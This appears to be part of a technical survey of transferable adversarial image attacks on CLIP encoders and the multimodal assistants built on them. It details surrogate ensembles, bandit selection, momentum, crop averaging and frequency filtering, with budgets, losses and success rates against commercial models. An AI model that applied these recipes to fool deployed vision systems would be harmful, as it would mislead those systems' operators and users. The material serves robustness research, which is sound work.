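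success rate = a log T + C

where T is the number of surrogates. Each doubling therefore adds the same number of percentage points. If going from 4 surrogates to 8 adds five points, so does going from 32 to 64, but the second gain takes 32 more models instead of 4. Liu and colleagues found that the slope a depends on the target's architecture, while C also varies with the attack settings and the chosen class. They describe success as "converging exponentially", but their own formula describes much slower growth.

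The fit shows a steady rise but doesn't establish its exact shape. The mean squared error was between 0.0023 and 0.0040 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the line typically missed by five or six percentage points. With 100 images, chance alone produces an error of about five points when the true rate is 50%. Other curves that flatten gradually might fit just as well. The law must eventually fail, because success can't exceed 100%. In their untargeted experiments, Liu and colleagues had to cut the budget to 2/255 to keep the success rate from reaching that limit.

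The law also doesn't separate the effect of using more surrogates from the effect of using more varied ones. A larger random set is more likely to include a model closely related to the target. For example, the 64 surrogates included five ResNets, and the targets included ResNeXts, a modified form of ResNet. Both groups were also trained on ImageNet, so the slope may be different for targets trained on other data.

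Liu and colleagues extended the experiment to 12 CLIP encoders, using a targeted attack on the image embedding. Success again rose with the number of surrogates, but that number doubled fewer than four times, compared with six for the classifiers. The targets were multimodal assistants, and GPT-4 judged their answers. This suggests that the trend holds with CLIP surrogates, but it doesn't test the law on CLIP zero-shot classifiers.

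### Drawing surrogates from a pool

Attacking 64 encoders at every step takes a lot of compute, so Huang and colleagues' attack, X-Transfer, uses only a few at a time from a larger pool. It treats the choice of encoders as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must decide which of several slot machines to play. Each encoder is one machine, or arm, and the reward is high if the current perturbation has not yet fooled that encoder.

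To make its universal perturbation, the attack starts with a random pattern and repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of 1,024 ImageNet images and add the pattern to each.
2. Give every encoder in the pool the score Rᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ). Here Rᵢ is a running average of its past rewards, nᵢ is how often the attack has chosen it, and n is the total number of choices so far.
3. Choose the k encoders with the highest scores.
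4. For each of these, compute the average cosine similarity between its embeddings of the clean and altered images. This is both the loss to minimise and the new reward, so update Rᵢ with it.
5. Average the k losses, move every value of the pattern by 0.5/255 in the direction that lowers the average, and clip the pattern to 12/255.

The first part of the score favours encoders that are still hard to fool, and the second favours those that the attack has rarely tried. For example, if the attack has made 1,000 choices so far, an encoder chosen 100 times scores 1.17 with an average reward of 0.8 and 0.67 with an average reward of 0.3. An encoder with an average reward of 0.5 that has been chosen only ten times scores 1.68, so the attack chooses it first. For a targeted pattern, success means a high similarity to the target text, so the preference is reversed.

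Huang and colleagues tested the patterns on the same nine CLIP encoders as the older methods. None of these encoders was in the pools. The table again gives the relative loss of performance, in per cent, for zero-shot classification and caption retrieval. For the targeted patterns, Huang and colleagues added the attacker's text to the class list. The last column gives the share of images whose closest text was the attacker's, averaged over ten target texts.

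| Pool size | Encoders per step | Average of 8 datasets | ImageNet | Captions | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 48.4 | 31.2 | 42.3 | – |
| 16 | 4 | 69.2 | 56.0 | 63.7 | 75.8 |
| 32 | 8 | 73.6 | 62.8 | 70.1 | 79.7 |
| 64 | 16 | 75.6 | 63.4 | 71.8 | 80.4 |

Under a logarithmic law, each doubling of the number of encoders would add the same amount. From 1 encoder to 16, the average rose by 5.2 points per doubling, but the next doubling added 4.4 points and the last only 2.0. Part of this flattening is a ceiling effect, since the pool of 16 had already removed 97.5% of the encoders' accuracy on CIFAR-100. A ceiling can't explain the flattening on ImageNet, where the last doubling added 0.6 points although more than a third of the accuracy remained.

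Pool size seems to have a stronger effect in two further experiments, but Huang and colleagues also weakened the penalty on the size of the perturbation or patch as the pool grew. The larger pools could therefore produce larger perturbations or patches, which may account for much of the increase in average loss. When they replaced the fixed budget with a penalty on the pattern's overall length, the average loss rose from 74.0% to 82.9% and 89.7% as the pool grew from 16 to 32 and 64. With a visible patch that replaces part of the image, it rose from 49.9% to 55.9% and 96.0%.

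### What the selection rule contributes

X-Transfer keeps about nine tenths of its improvement over a single encoder when random choice replaces the bandit. With the pool of 16 encoders, choosing four at random for each step gave a 66.9% loss of accuracy, compared with 69.2% for the full bandit rule. A simpler rule that uses the same rewards but chooses at random half the time reached 69.0%. Huang and colleagues call the reward the main driver of the attack's success, but their results suggest that the pool matters more. They report no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much of the two-point difference between random choice and the full rule is chance.

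The number of encoders used per step also matters little. Choosing a single encoder at each step worked about as well as using all 16. One pass through ImageNet takes roughly 1,250 steps, so each encoder still contributes to the pattern many times. This resembles ordinary neural network training, where each step uses a small batch of data but the model learns from the whole set.

Runs took 0.3 GPU-days with one encoder per step, 2.3 with four, 2.5 with eight, 7.6 with twelve and 8.0 with all 16. GPU time doesn't rise evenly with the number of encoders because they differ in size and the rule doesn't choose them equally often.

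A larger pool of surrogates doesn't help if the attack uses the wrong loss function. When Huang and colleagues combined their selection rule and pool of 16 with the loss function from the older ETU attack, accuracy fell by an average of 48.2%, slightly less than the 49.8% drop ETU achieved with one surrogate.

X-Transfer's rates can't be compared directly with those of attacks that compute a new perturbation for each image, which is an easier task and often comes with a larger budget. The advantage of X-Transfer's universal pattern is that the attacker computes it once and can then add it to any number of images with almost no further computation. The attack by Nie and colleagues takes about 245 seconds per image with three surrogates, so 2.3 GPU-days would be enough for only about 800 images, if the hardware were comparable.

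### Number or variety

X-Transfer's larger pools also contain a different mix of encoders from the smallest one. ResNets, which are poor surrogates for ViTs, make up a quarter of the pool of 16 but only 9% of the pool of 32 and 5% of the pool of 64. The largest pool also adds the biggest ViTs, including several H/14 models, which the attack selected especially often. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better surrogates rather than more of them.

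The pools contain fewer distinct models than their sizes suggest. The two larger pools include both the epoch-31 and epoch-32 checkpoints of the B/32, B/16 and L/14 models trained on LAION-400M. The pool of 64 also has three versions of the same ConvNeXt-XXL. These near-duplicates should add very little, which may be one reason the last doubling helped so little.

Zhao and colleagues took the opposite approach and looked for a few surrogates that complement each other. They first compared pairs with the same patch size and chose the B/32 models from OpenAI and LAION, partly because this pair worked well on Claude, one of the models they were attacking. The procedure therefore used some feedback from a target. They then added one encoder with 16-pixel patches, OpenAI's B/16, and one with 14-pixel patches, LAION's "G/14". They report that choosing surrogates this way brings clear gains even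 with plain averaging.

They also discarded a DINOv2 model at the start because adversarial images made with it transferred poorly. This may have been a mistake, because in Inkawhich and colleagues' experiments, adding DINOv2 to two CLIP surrogates roughly halved the remaining accuracy on OxfordPets. A model's usefulness in an ensemble depends on what the other members lack, which can't be measured by ranking surrogates individually.

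The attack method can matter more than the number and variety of surrogate encoders. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) credits MPCAttack with improving transfer by optimising the representations of diverse encoders together. But on commercial models, Nie and colleagues' attack reached 71.7% success with three CLIP surrogates and three augmented views of each image, slightly more than the 69.7% they measured for MPCAttack with six surrogates.

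## Augmentation, momentum and choice of target

An attacker can also improve transfer from the same surrogates by changing how each step of the attack is computed. An attack that follows a surrogate's gradient exactly exploits that network's peculiarities, which is why ten small steps on a ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 less often than one large step did. The usual remedy is to average the gradient over changes to the image, such as shifting or resizing, that should have little effect on another model.

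### Momentum

The cheapest average is over the attack's own past steps. Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running total G, which starts at zero:

G ← μG + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(G), −ε, ε )

The decay factor μ sets how much of the earlier total carries over. Dividing by ‖∇L‖₁, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, keeps a few steps with large gradients from dominating the total.

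Suppose that at one colour value the gradient has a steady part of 1 and a part that flips between 3 and −3. The gradient is then 4, −2, 4, −2 over four steps, and the attack moves the value up and down with no net change. With μ = 1 and no rescaling, the running totals are 4, 2, 6, 4, so every step raises the value. Transfer improves if other models share the steady part.

Wang and colleagues tested momentum in a ten-step untargeted attack on a ResNet-50, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. Momentum raised the average misclassification rate on seven other undefended ImageNet classifiers from 19.6% to 34.3%. On VGG-16 the rate rose to 57.9%, slightly higher than with one large step. The attack already fooled the ResNet-50 nearly every time without momentum, so almost all of the improvement was in transfer to other models.

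The evidence with CLIP surrogates is less consistent. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) used three CLIP encoders to make images resemble a target picture. A language model judged whether the attacks succeeded, using a similarity threshold of 0.5. At a perturbation limit of 16/255, average success on three commercial models was 38% without momentum and 60% with it.

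*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) added momentum to a different attack, with the same budget and a success threshold of 0.3. The success rate rose from 78% to 91% on Gemini 2.0 but fell from 95% to 93% on GPT-4o and from 29% to 20% on Claude 3.5. Each figure comes from 100 images, so the two falls could be due to chance.

### Random transformations

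Resizing and padding works on the surrogate's input. Before each gradient calculation, the attack resizes the altered image at random and pads it with blank pixels to a fixed size. The attack is then optimising an average over transformations T:

maximise E[ L( T(x + δ) ) ]

A pattern that works only at one exact scale and position contributes little to this average.

Translation invariance applies the same idea to shifts. Computing a gradient for every shifted copy would be slow, so the usual method computes one gradient and blurs it with a small kernel W, which weights the different shifts:

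∇L ← W ∗ ∇L

This shortcut assumes that shifting the image shifts the gradient without otherwise changing it. That is roughly true of convolutional networks but not of ViTs, because of their fixed patch grid. When Zhao and colleagues compared gradients for overlapping views of an image, the ResNet-50's pattern stayed consistent while the ViT's changed drastically. Computing gradients on images that have actually been shifted is therefore safer for ViT surrogates.

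Frequency-domain augmentation uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which expresses an image as a sum of waves, from low frequencies (gradual changes in brightness) to high ones (fine texture). The attack adds a little noise to the image, multiplies the strength of each wave by a random factor near 1, converts the result back into an image and computes the gradient at that image. Networks differ in how much they rely on each frequency, so this approximates attacking several slightly different models.

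These techniques come from research on ImageNet classifiers, and few tests isolate their effects on CLIP surrogates. SSA-CWA, for example, combines frequency augmentation with the common-weakness method, so its success rates don't show how much each contributes. Li and colleagues compared several transformations within one attack and found that rotation and translation transferred fairly well, while random colour changes did much worse. The largest measured effect is in Xu and colleagues' UnivIntruder, which lost most of its success without its random transformations, but that test removed all of them at once.

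### Matching random crops

Li and colleagues built M-Attack around one transformation, a random crop enlarged to full size. At each step, the attack applies this to the altered image and moves the crop's embedding towards that of a random crop of the target image. It averages the loss over three CLIP ViTs, two from OpenAI and a large one trained on LAION data, and runs for 300 steps with a perturbation limit of 16/255.

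Cropping the altered image is essential. Without any cropping, the attack reached the highest similarity between the two whole images but transferred worst, a clear sign of overfitting. Cropping the target picture made little difference.

Crop size also affects success. The table gives the average success on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, again with 100 images and a threshold of 0.3.

| Share of the image in each crop | Average success |
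|---|---|
| 10–40% | 40% |
| 10–90% | 61% |
| 50–90% | 67% |
| 50–100% | 66% |

Two crops that each cover more than half of an image must overlap, but smaller crops may not. Li and colleagues argue that the overlap keeps the content consistent from step to step, while the parts that differ add detail. They also argue that the attack transfers because it adds recognisable details of the target to local regions, especially near the centre, which most crops include.

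A simpler possible explanation is that the perturbation transfers better because it no longer depends on one alignment with the ViT's patch grid. Cropping, rotation and translation all change how the pixels line up with the grid, while colour changes do not. We can't tell from Li and colleagues' comparison which explanation is right, because every transformation that worked well changed both the visible region and the alignment.

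They also sketch a proof that matching local regions can have a lower cost than matching whole images. This is weak evidence that local matching improves transfer, because the version with the best whole-image match on the surrogates transferred worst.

### Why successive crops disagree

In M-Attack-V2, Zhao and colleagues first measured M-Attack's gradients. They kept the target crop fixed, took two random crops of the altered image and compared the gradients where the crops overlapped. The cosine similarity fell below 0.1 once the overlap was less than 80% of the total area the crops covered. In the full attack, where the target crop also changes, the cosine similarity between successive gradients was close to zero.

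They attribute this mainly to the patch grid, because attention spreads the effect of a small shift through the whole network. The gradients are also spiky, so two similar patterns a few pixels apart can have almost no overlap.

A low cosine doesn't mean that the crops share nothing. Two random directions in 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so 0.1 is a real signal under a lot of noise. M-Attack-V2 tries to recover it by averaging the gradients of K crops at each step. Write each crop's gradient as

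gₖ = ḡ + ξₖ

where ḡ is the mean over all possible crops and ξₖ is the residual peculiar to crop k. If σ² is the average squared length of a residual and ρ the average correlation between two residuals, then

Var( (1/K) Σₖ gₖ ) ≤ σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρσ²

For K = 10 crops and ρ = 0.1, the bound is 0.10σ² + 0.09σ², or 19% of a single crop's variance. With 100 crops it is still 10.9%, because averaging doesn't remove the correlated part. Averaging over an ensemble of correlated surrogates is limited in the same way.

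If the crops are drawn independently and nothing else varies, ρ is zero and ten crops reduce the variance to 10% of its value for one crop. ρ is positive when the crops in one step share some other random element, as in M-Attack-V2, which compares all ten with the same randomly transformed copy of the target.

Averaging gradients over more crops brings the attack's direction closer to the shared direction ḡ. If the gradients of any two crops have a cosine of 0.1 and their residuals are uncorrelated, a single crop's gradient has a cosine of 0.32 with ḡ, the average of ten has 0.73, and the average of 100 has 0.96. But ḡ comes from the surrogates, so aligning with it more closely helps only to the extent that the target model shares it.

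Momentum also reduces gradient noise, without extra gradient computations. M-Attack-V2 keeps a running average of the gradient that retains 90% of its previous value at each step. If the noise is independent between steps, this cuts the variance to about 5% of a single gradient's, the same reduction as averaging 19 crops. The drawback is that the older gradients were computed on earlier versions of the image.

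This overlap may explain why momentum adds little once an attack averages crops. In a version of M-Attack-V2 with sign steps, momentum raised average success across GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 only from 78% to 80%. The standard version reached 88% with Adam, an optimiser that uses momentum and also divides each gradient value by its typical size.

### Crop averaging and auxiliary targets

M-Attack-V2 also changes what the crops aim at. Cropping the target picture heavily, as M-Attack does, moves the destination at every step and can cut out the very object the attacker wants the victim to see. M-Attack-V2 transforms the target only mildly and adds two auxiliary images, the photographs in a large collection whose CLIP embeddings are closest to the target's. Each crop then maximises

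similarity to the target + 0.3 × average similarity to the auxiliary images

Zhao and colleagues justify this with upper bounds on the distance between the destination and the target's embedding. The bound is Lα for heavy cropping and Lα′ + d for mildly transformed auxiliary images. L limits how fast the embedding can change with the pixels, α and α′ are the sizes of the two transformations, and d is the distance from the auxiliary images' embeddings to the target's. Comparing upper bounds doesn't show which method has the smaller actual distance, and d isn't necessarily small. For example, if an auxiliary image's embedding and the target's both have length 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.8, they are 0.63 apart.

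The ablations are better evidence. The next table shows attack success on two commercial models at 16/255. All runs use the same four CLIP surrogates and a threshold of 0.3.

| Version | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Full M-Attack-V2 | 58% | 68% |
| Without momentum | 46% | 70% |
| Without crop averaging | 44% | 57% |
| Without crop averaging or auxiliary images | 32% | 49% |

Removing crop averaging lowers the scores by 14 and 11 points. Removing the auxiliary images as well lowers them by another 12 and 8. Momentum seems to help on one model but not the other.

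Most of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs. Apparently identical settings gave 58% on GPT-6 Luna in this test and 76% in Zhao and colleagues' main comparison, with 100 image pairs each time. Only the combined loss of 26 and 19 points clearly exceeds that variation.

Increasing the number of crops per step from 5 to 40 raised success modestly, from 62% to 70% on GPT-6 Astra and from 60% to 70% on GPT-6.1 Sol, but required about eight times as much computation. On GPT-6 Luna, success ranged from 58% to 80% across settings, with no consistent trend.

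### Away from the image, towards a text or towards a picture

The auxiliary images help define a target embedding, which the untargeted attack lacks. "Away From Start" only pushes the embedding away from the clean image, and the embeddings in two encoders may move in unrelated directions. A target text or image has a corresponding embedding in every surrogate, so the attack can move the adversarial image's embedding toward it in each one.

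There are reasons to expect a picture to work better than a text as the target. CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy different parts of the shared space, so even an accurate caption typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 to 0.3 with its photograph. Pulling an image's embedding further towards a text may move it to a region where no real photograph lies and where nothing in training would make different encoders agree. A target photograph's embedding lies among those of other real photographs in every encoder, and a photograph also specifies far more detail than a short text.

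Li and colleagues credit AttackVLM, a 2023 attack that used CLIP and BLIP as surrogates, with showing that matching image features works better than matching an image to a text. Most later attacks on vision-language models also match image features. UnivIntruder is a partial exception. Its target is a text, but it matches changes in the embeddings, which avoids much of the problem caused by image and text embeddings lying in separate regions.

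The comparison between untargeted and targeted attacks is less clear. With Huang and colleagues' pool of 16 encoders, the untargeted universal perturbation removed 69.2% of the victim models' accuracy, and the text-targeted perturbations left less than a quarter of images correctly classified. Aiming at a text didn't obviously weaken the attack, but the two figures come from different classification tasks, because only the targeted test included the attacker's text in the list of classes.

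A fair comparison would make all three kinds of perturbation with the same surrogates, steps and budget, and then measure accuracy after attack on the same classes. None of these studies does that. The evidence supports preferring target pictures when attackers want a particular description, but that preference may not hold when they only want a wrong label.

### Late layers, dropout and agreement

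O-Attack, by Nie and colleagues, targets both an image and a text. It raises the altered image's similarity to the target image, and also its similarity to a caption of the target minus its similarity to a caption of the original, which pushes the altered image away from its original content.

O-Attack uses the outputs of several late layers rather than only the final embedding. It passes each output through the encoder's own final projection into the space shared with text. It uses the last 15 layers of the large LAION ViT and the last four of each OpenAI ViT. A perturbation that works at all these depths should depend less on how one surrogate computes its final embedding.

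O-Attack also applies dropout, which switches off a random fraction of the encoder's connections and outputs, so each pass uses a slightly different network. The upper limit on that fraction rises during the attack, from 10% to 15% for the large model and from 5% to 10% for the smaller two. This resembles MBA, the ensemble method that attacks sampled variants of a surrogate's weights.

The third component penalises disagreement. If r is the set of similarity scores from every surrogate and crop, the attack maximises

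mean(r) − λ · variance(r)

separately for the picture and the text, and adds the two with a weight. Suppose that one perturbation scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 on three surrogates and another scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.55. The first has the higher mean, 0.60 against 0.58. With λ = 1, the penalty reduces these to 0.55 and 0.58, so the attack prefers the second.

Nie and colleagues give a reason to expect better transfer from this. If the target model's score were a reweighted average of the surrogates' scores, then

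target's score ≥ mean(r) − √κ · standard deviation(r)

where κ measures how far the weights are from equal. For a target that behaves exactly like one of three surrogates, κ is 2. The guaranteed score is then 0.29 for the first perturbation and 0.55 for the second. But a commercial model with its own training data need not behave like any mixture of the surrogates, and Nie and colleagues say that their evidence of similar representations doesn't establish this.

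The ablation used six commercial models, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and a success threshold of 0.5. Every version in the table includes the disagreement penalty.

| Layers and dropout | Target picture only | Target picture and text |
|---|---|---|
| Final image layer, no dropout | 59.8% | 60.7% |
| Late image layers, no dropout | – | 71.2% |
| Late image layers, dropout | 64.2% | 81.4% |

The text adds less than one point when the attack uses only the final image layer, but 17 points when it uses late layers and dropout. Late layers and dropout together add only 4 points without the text. The gain from each component evidently depends on which others are used.

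Dropout's contribution is probably smaller than the 10 points in the table. With three other schedules, the attack reached 72.7%, 74.0% and 75.8%, only 2 to 5 points better than with no dropout. One of these reversed the chosen schedule's ranges, starting high and ending low. The chosen schedule was the best of the four on the victim models themselves. The weaker versions' success rates on each model are also all whole-number percentages, which suggests they were tested on 100 images, while the full attack was tested on 1,000.

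The penalty's effect is unknown because none of these versions removes only the penalty. The simplest version beats M-Attack by 59.8% to 39.7%, but it apparently also averages ten crops per step and uses Adam. Crop averaging could account for most of that difference.

### Filtering by frequency

FRA-Attack, by Yuan and colleagues, uses the DCT in two places, the first of which is the loss. It applies the DCT along the sequence of patch features inside the surrogate, keeps the strongest high-frequency components and matches them between the altered image and the target. Low-frequency components mostly repeat what the image's overall embedding already contains, so the high-frequency ones should add detail.

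The second is the gradient with respect to the pixels. FRA-Attack transforms it, weakens the high frequencies and transforms it back. Each component is multiplied by

(1 − d)^1.5

where d runs from 0 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest. A component halfway up the range keeps 35% of its strength. Yuan and colleagues argue that fine-grained gradient noise is where surrogates differ most. Favouring high frequencies in the features and suppressing them in the pixel gradient isn't a contradiction, since a distinctive object part can vary sharply from patch to patch and still have a fairly smooth shape in pixels.

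| Version | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FRA-Attack | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| Without the gradient filter | 39.0% | 72.7% | 53.1% |
| Without the high-frequency loss | 38.7% | 74.0% | 48.1% |

Removing the filter lowers the average by 2.4 points, and removing the high-frequency loss lowers it by 3.8. The filter seems to weaken the attack slightly on Gemini. The table has no version with both removed, so it doesn't show how much they contribute together. Each effect is small compared with the 22 points the same attack gained from momentum.

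### Comparisons with equal surrogates, steps and budget

Many published comparisons change the surrogates along with the method. For example, M-Attack-V2 normally uses four encoders and M-Attack uses three. The next table includes only comparisons in which both attacks used the same surrogates, 300 steps and a budget of 16/255. Each rate is an average over six commercial models. Rates from different studies are not comparable, because the victims differ and Zhao and colleagues use a threshold of 0.3 while the others use 0.5.

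| Study | Surrogates | Earlier attack | Later attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Three CLIP models | M-Attack, 34.7% | M-Attack-V2 without auxiliary images, 53.3% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Three CLIP models | M-Attack-V2 without auxiliary images, 53.3% | FRA-Attack, 59.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Three CLIP models, DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B | MPCAttack, 72.2% | M-Attack-V2, 85.7% |
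| Nie and colleagues | Three CLIP models | M-Attack, 39.7% | O-Attack, 81.4% |
| Nie and colleagues | Four CLIP models | M-Attack-V2, 69.2% | O-Attack, 82.2% |

The first row is the best evidence for crop averaging. Yuan and colleagues used 1,000 image pairs and gave every attack momentum, so the 19-point gain comes mainly from averaging crops and augmenting the target less aggressively. M-Attack-V2 still did better than M-Attack when the surrogate was a single ViT-B/16, but success rates were very low, averaging 9% and 2% respectively on three commercial models.

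FRA-Attack's lead over M-Attack-V2 is less secure. Yuan and colleagues removed the auxiliary images to keep external pictures out of the comparison, but those images added 8 to 12 points in Zhao and colleagues' ablation, which is more than FRA-Attack's lead of less than 7 points.

M-Attack-V2's advantage over MPCAttack comes from the three GPT-6 models, where its success rate was 24 to 32 points higher. On the other three models, both attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time, so their rates could differ by at most 2 points.

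O-Attack also outperforms M-Attack at smaller budgets. With the same three surrogates, Nie and colleagues measured 47.7% for O-Attack and 12.2% for M-Attack at 8/255, and 67.3% and 29.7% at 12/255. The 13-point margin over M-Attack-V2 with four surrogates is a better estimate of what O-Attack's own ideas contribute, since both attacks average ten crops per step. That margin still includes the benefit of captions, which M-Attack-V2 doesn't use.

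Attacks that run for the same number of steps can require different amounts of computation, however. Zhao and colleagues report that M-Attack-V2 does better with 100 steps than M-Attack does with 500, but at ten crops per step it computes gradients for 1,000 crops rather than 500. A version with two crops per step still gained 6 points on GPT-4o and 13 on Claude 3.7, and took only 24 seconds per image, against 22 for M-Attack.

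The same correction shrinks O-Attack's lead over MPCAttack from 12 points to 2, because only O-Attack's three-crop version (86 seconds per image) is about as fast as MPCAttack (79 seconds). The three-crop version also outperformed M-Attack-V2 in less than a third of the time, reaching 71.7%, while M-Attack-V2 took 283 seconds per image to reach 69.2%.

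## Shared weights and shared pretraining data

Adversarial images can transfer between two CLIP encoders because the encoders share weights or have similar training data. Shared weights matter much more. If a system runs a public checkpoint unchanged, anyone who guesses which checkpoint it is has white-box access. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but how much this protects the system depends heavily on the attack. For separately trained encoders, a common data source seems to increase transfer only a little.

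### Public weights used unchanged

Inkawhich and colleagues argue that attackers can often guess which checkpoint a target uses, because few organisations train models of this size, they share them on a handful of platforms, and users can run them without fine-tuning. Hugging Face's download counts can help an attacker choose which checkpoint to try first, but they are only a rough guide to what a particular company runs because they don't measure deployment.

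How much a correct guess helps the attacker depends on the task. For images made on OpenAI's ViT-L/14 with a perturbation budget of 16/255, it lowers accuracy under attack from an average of 70% to 8% on ImageNet-20, but only from 20% to 0.2% on Food101.

The most downloaded model in June 2023, OpenAI's L/14, isn't automatically the best choice, because it transfers poorly. On ImageNet-100, it compares with LAION's H/14 like this:

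| Surrogate | Accuracy left if the victim runs OpenAI's L/14 | Average left on the six other encoders |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI L/14 | 3% | 56% |
| LAION H/14 | 15% | 28% |

The last column leaves out both surrogates. With these figures, the L/14 does more damage on average than the H/14 only if the attacker is at least 70% sure that the victim runs the L/14.

Some attacks lose little effectiveness when the attacker guesses wrong about the target model. Inkawhich and colleagues also started from random noise instead of a photograph and optimised it for 500 steps towards the text of a chosen class, using LAION's B/32 and H/14 as surrogates. The H/14 assigned every image to the chosen class. OpenAI's L/14, which was not a surrogate, did so for 78% of the images on OxfordPets and 94% on ImageNet-20. This is probably easier than altering a photograph, because noise has no visible content to override.

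Many larger systems also contain a public CLIP encoder, which their developers usually name. Huang and colleagues tested two pairs of open text-generating models that share an image encoder. They added the universal pattern from their pool of 64 surrogates to the images, with a budget of 12/255, and measured the relative loss in caption quality on MSCOCO and in accuracy on OK-VQA, a set of questions about pictures. None of the surrogates was the encoder used in these models.

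| System | Image encoder | Loss on captions | Loss on questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-3B | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 53% | 28% |
| LLaVA-7B | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 30% | 32% |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 64% | 54% |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 29% | 18% |

An attack can damage two systems with the same encoder to quite different degrees. The language model and the layers that connect it to the encoder affect how much a disturbed embedding changes the answer. Image size may also contribute to the difference between BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, since MiniGPT-4 takes larger images and Huang and colleagues had to rescale the pattern for both.

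### Systems built on CLIP

Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *As Firm As Their Foundations*, attacked more than 20 systems built on CLIP, using only public CLIP image encoders as surrogates. The systems label every pixel of an image (segmentation), locate objects, write captions or answer questions. Because these tasks use different parts of the encoder's output, the attack disturbs all of it:

minimise Σₗ Σₚ cos( fₗₚ(x + δ), fₗₚ(x) )

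Here fₗₚ is the encoder's internal vector at layer l and position p. Each position is either an image patch or the extra token that summarises the whole image. A ViT-B/16 has 12 layers and, for a 224-pixel image, 197 positions, so the attack lowers 2,364 similarities at once. Hu and colleagues ran the attack for 250 steps with a perturbation budget of 8/255, randomly rescaling the image as it ran.

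The segmentation score is the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes, on a scale from 0 to 100. The next table groups 16 versions of the segmentation systems by type of image encoder and gives each group's average relative loss in this score on Pascal Context, a set of labelled photographs.

| Encoder in the target | Versions | ViT-B/16 surrogate | ConvNeXt-L surrogate |
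|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 83% | 59% |
| ViT-L | 3 | 73% | 56% |
| ConvNeXt | 3 | 63% | 90% |
| ResNet | 2 | 71% | 87% |

Surrogates worked best on targets of the same architecture type, convolutional or ViT, but every combination lowered the target's score by more than half on average. These attacks used half the perturbation budget of most CLIP-to-CLIP tests.

Hu and colleagues attacked a segmentation system called SAN and found that the public CLIP ViT-B/16 encoder was a better surrogate than DeOP, a rival system for the same task. Adversarial images made on the encoder, without any access to SAN, lowered SAN's score from 54.1 to 6.1, while images made on DeOP lowered it to 35.0. Attacking SAN directly through its own training loss lowered the score to 7.1. The attack on CLIP used a different loss from the other two, so some of its advantage may come from that loss.

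Object detectors' scores fell most on classes they had not seen in training. With the more effective surrogate, the detectors kept on average 29% of their clean score on familiar classes and 14% on new ones. Hu and colleagues point out that the detectors rely on CLIP's knowledge to recognise the new classes. Question answering was affected least. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA kept about two thirds of their accuracy, perhaps because such models can often guess an answer from the question alone.

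### Inherited weights or just similar ones

Hu and colleagues conclude that downstream systems inherit CLIP's weaknesses. They group the targets by architecture, not by starting checkpoint, so their main results can't establish this. They label their surrogates as trained on LAION data, so a target built on OpenAI's ViT-B/16 would have the same architecture as the matching surrogate but different weights. Their threat model also allows a target to contain the surrogate. The losses in the table may therefore mix white-box success, inherited weaknesses and ordinary transfer.

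Two of the targets, FC-CLIP and SED, help to separate the effects of shared weights and shared pretraining data. Both are segmentation systems available with a ConvNeXt-L encoder, and FC-CLIP keeps its CLIP encoder frozen. The next table shows their scores on COCO-Stuff, another segmentation dataset, after attacks on the CLIP ConvNeXt-L. Of the two older attacks, "spread" reduces the variation in the encoder's features and "distance" moves the features as far as possible from their clean values.

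| Attack | FC-CLIP, no rescaling | FC-CLIP, with rescaling | SED, no rescaling | SED, with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | – | 49.6 | – |
| Spread | 4.3 | 25.2 | 46.4 | 34.5 |
| Distance | 3.0 | 19.6 | 46.0 | 29.5 |
| Hu and colleagues' attack | 0.0 | 0.6 | 35.4 | 5.7 |

Without rescaling, the attacks destroyed FC-CLIP's output and did far less damage to SED's, although the architecture is the same. Random rescaling, which usually helps transfer, made every attack stronger on SED and weaker on FC-CLIP. This would be expected if FC-CLIP contained exactly the surrogate's weights and SED contained different ones. In that case, FC-CLIP's result is a white-box success, and SED's better illustrates transfer when only the architecture and perhaps the starting point are shared. A good attack still removed almost nine tenths of SED's score. In the same experiment, one row for the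 ViT surrogate repeats six of its seven figures from a different test, so the published results may contain copying errors.

*Bridging the Task Gap* (Liu, Liang et al., 2025) tested transfer between OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50 and DenseCLIP, an object detector known to have been fine-tuned from it. Liu and colleagues attacked each model, using ten steps and a budget of 8/255, and tested the resulting images on the other. For CLIP, they measured how often the correct caption ranked first for an image.

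| Attacked model | CLIP, right caption first | DenseCLIP, detection score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 24.0 |
| CLIP | 0.1% | 20.3 |
| DenseCLIP | 42.1% | 0.0 |

Each attack severely degraded the model whose gradients it used, but removed only 15% of the detection score or 9% of the retrieval score on the other model. An encoder that inherits its weights from another model can therefore be a fairly poor surrogate for that model, and vice versa.

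Liu and colleagues suggest that an attack on the detector overfits to features used for drawing boxes around objects, which CLIP doesn't use. Their own method reaches 79% on DenseCLIP and 99.5% on CLIP, but it uses 6/255 of the budget on the detector's gradients and 2/255 on CLIP's. It is therefore a white-box attack on both models, and its results don't measure how well images transfer between them.

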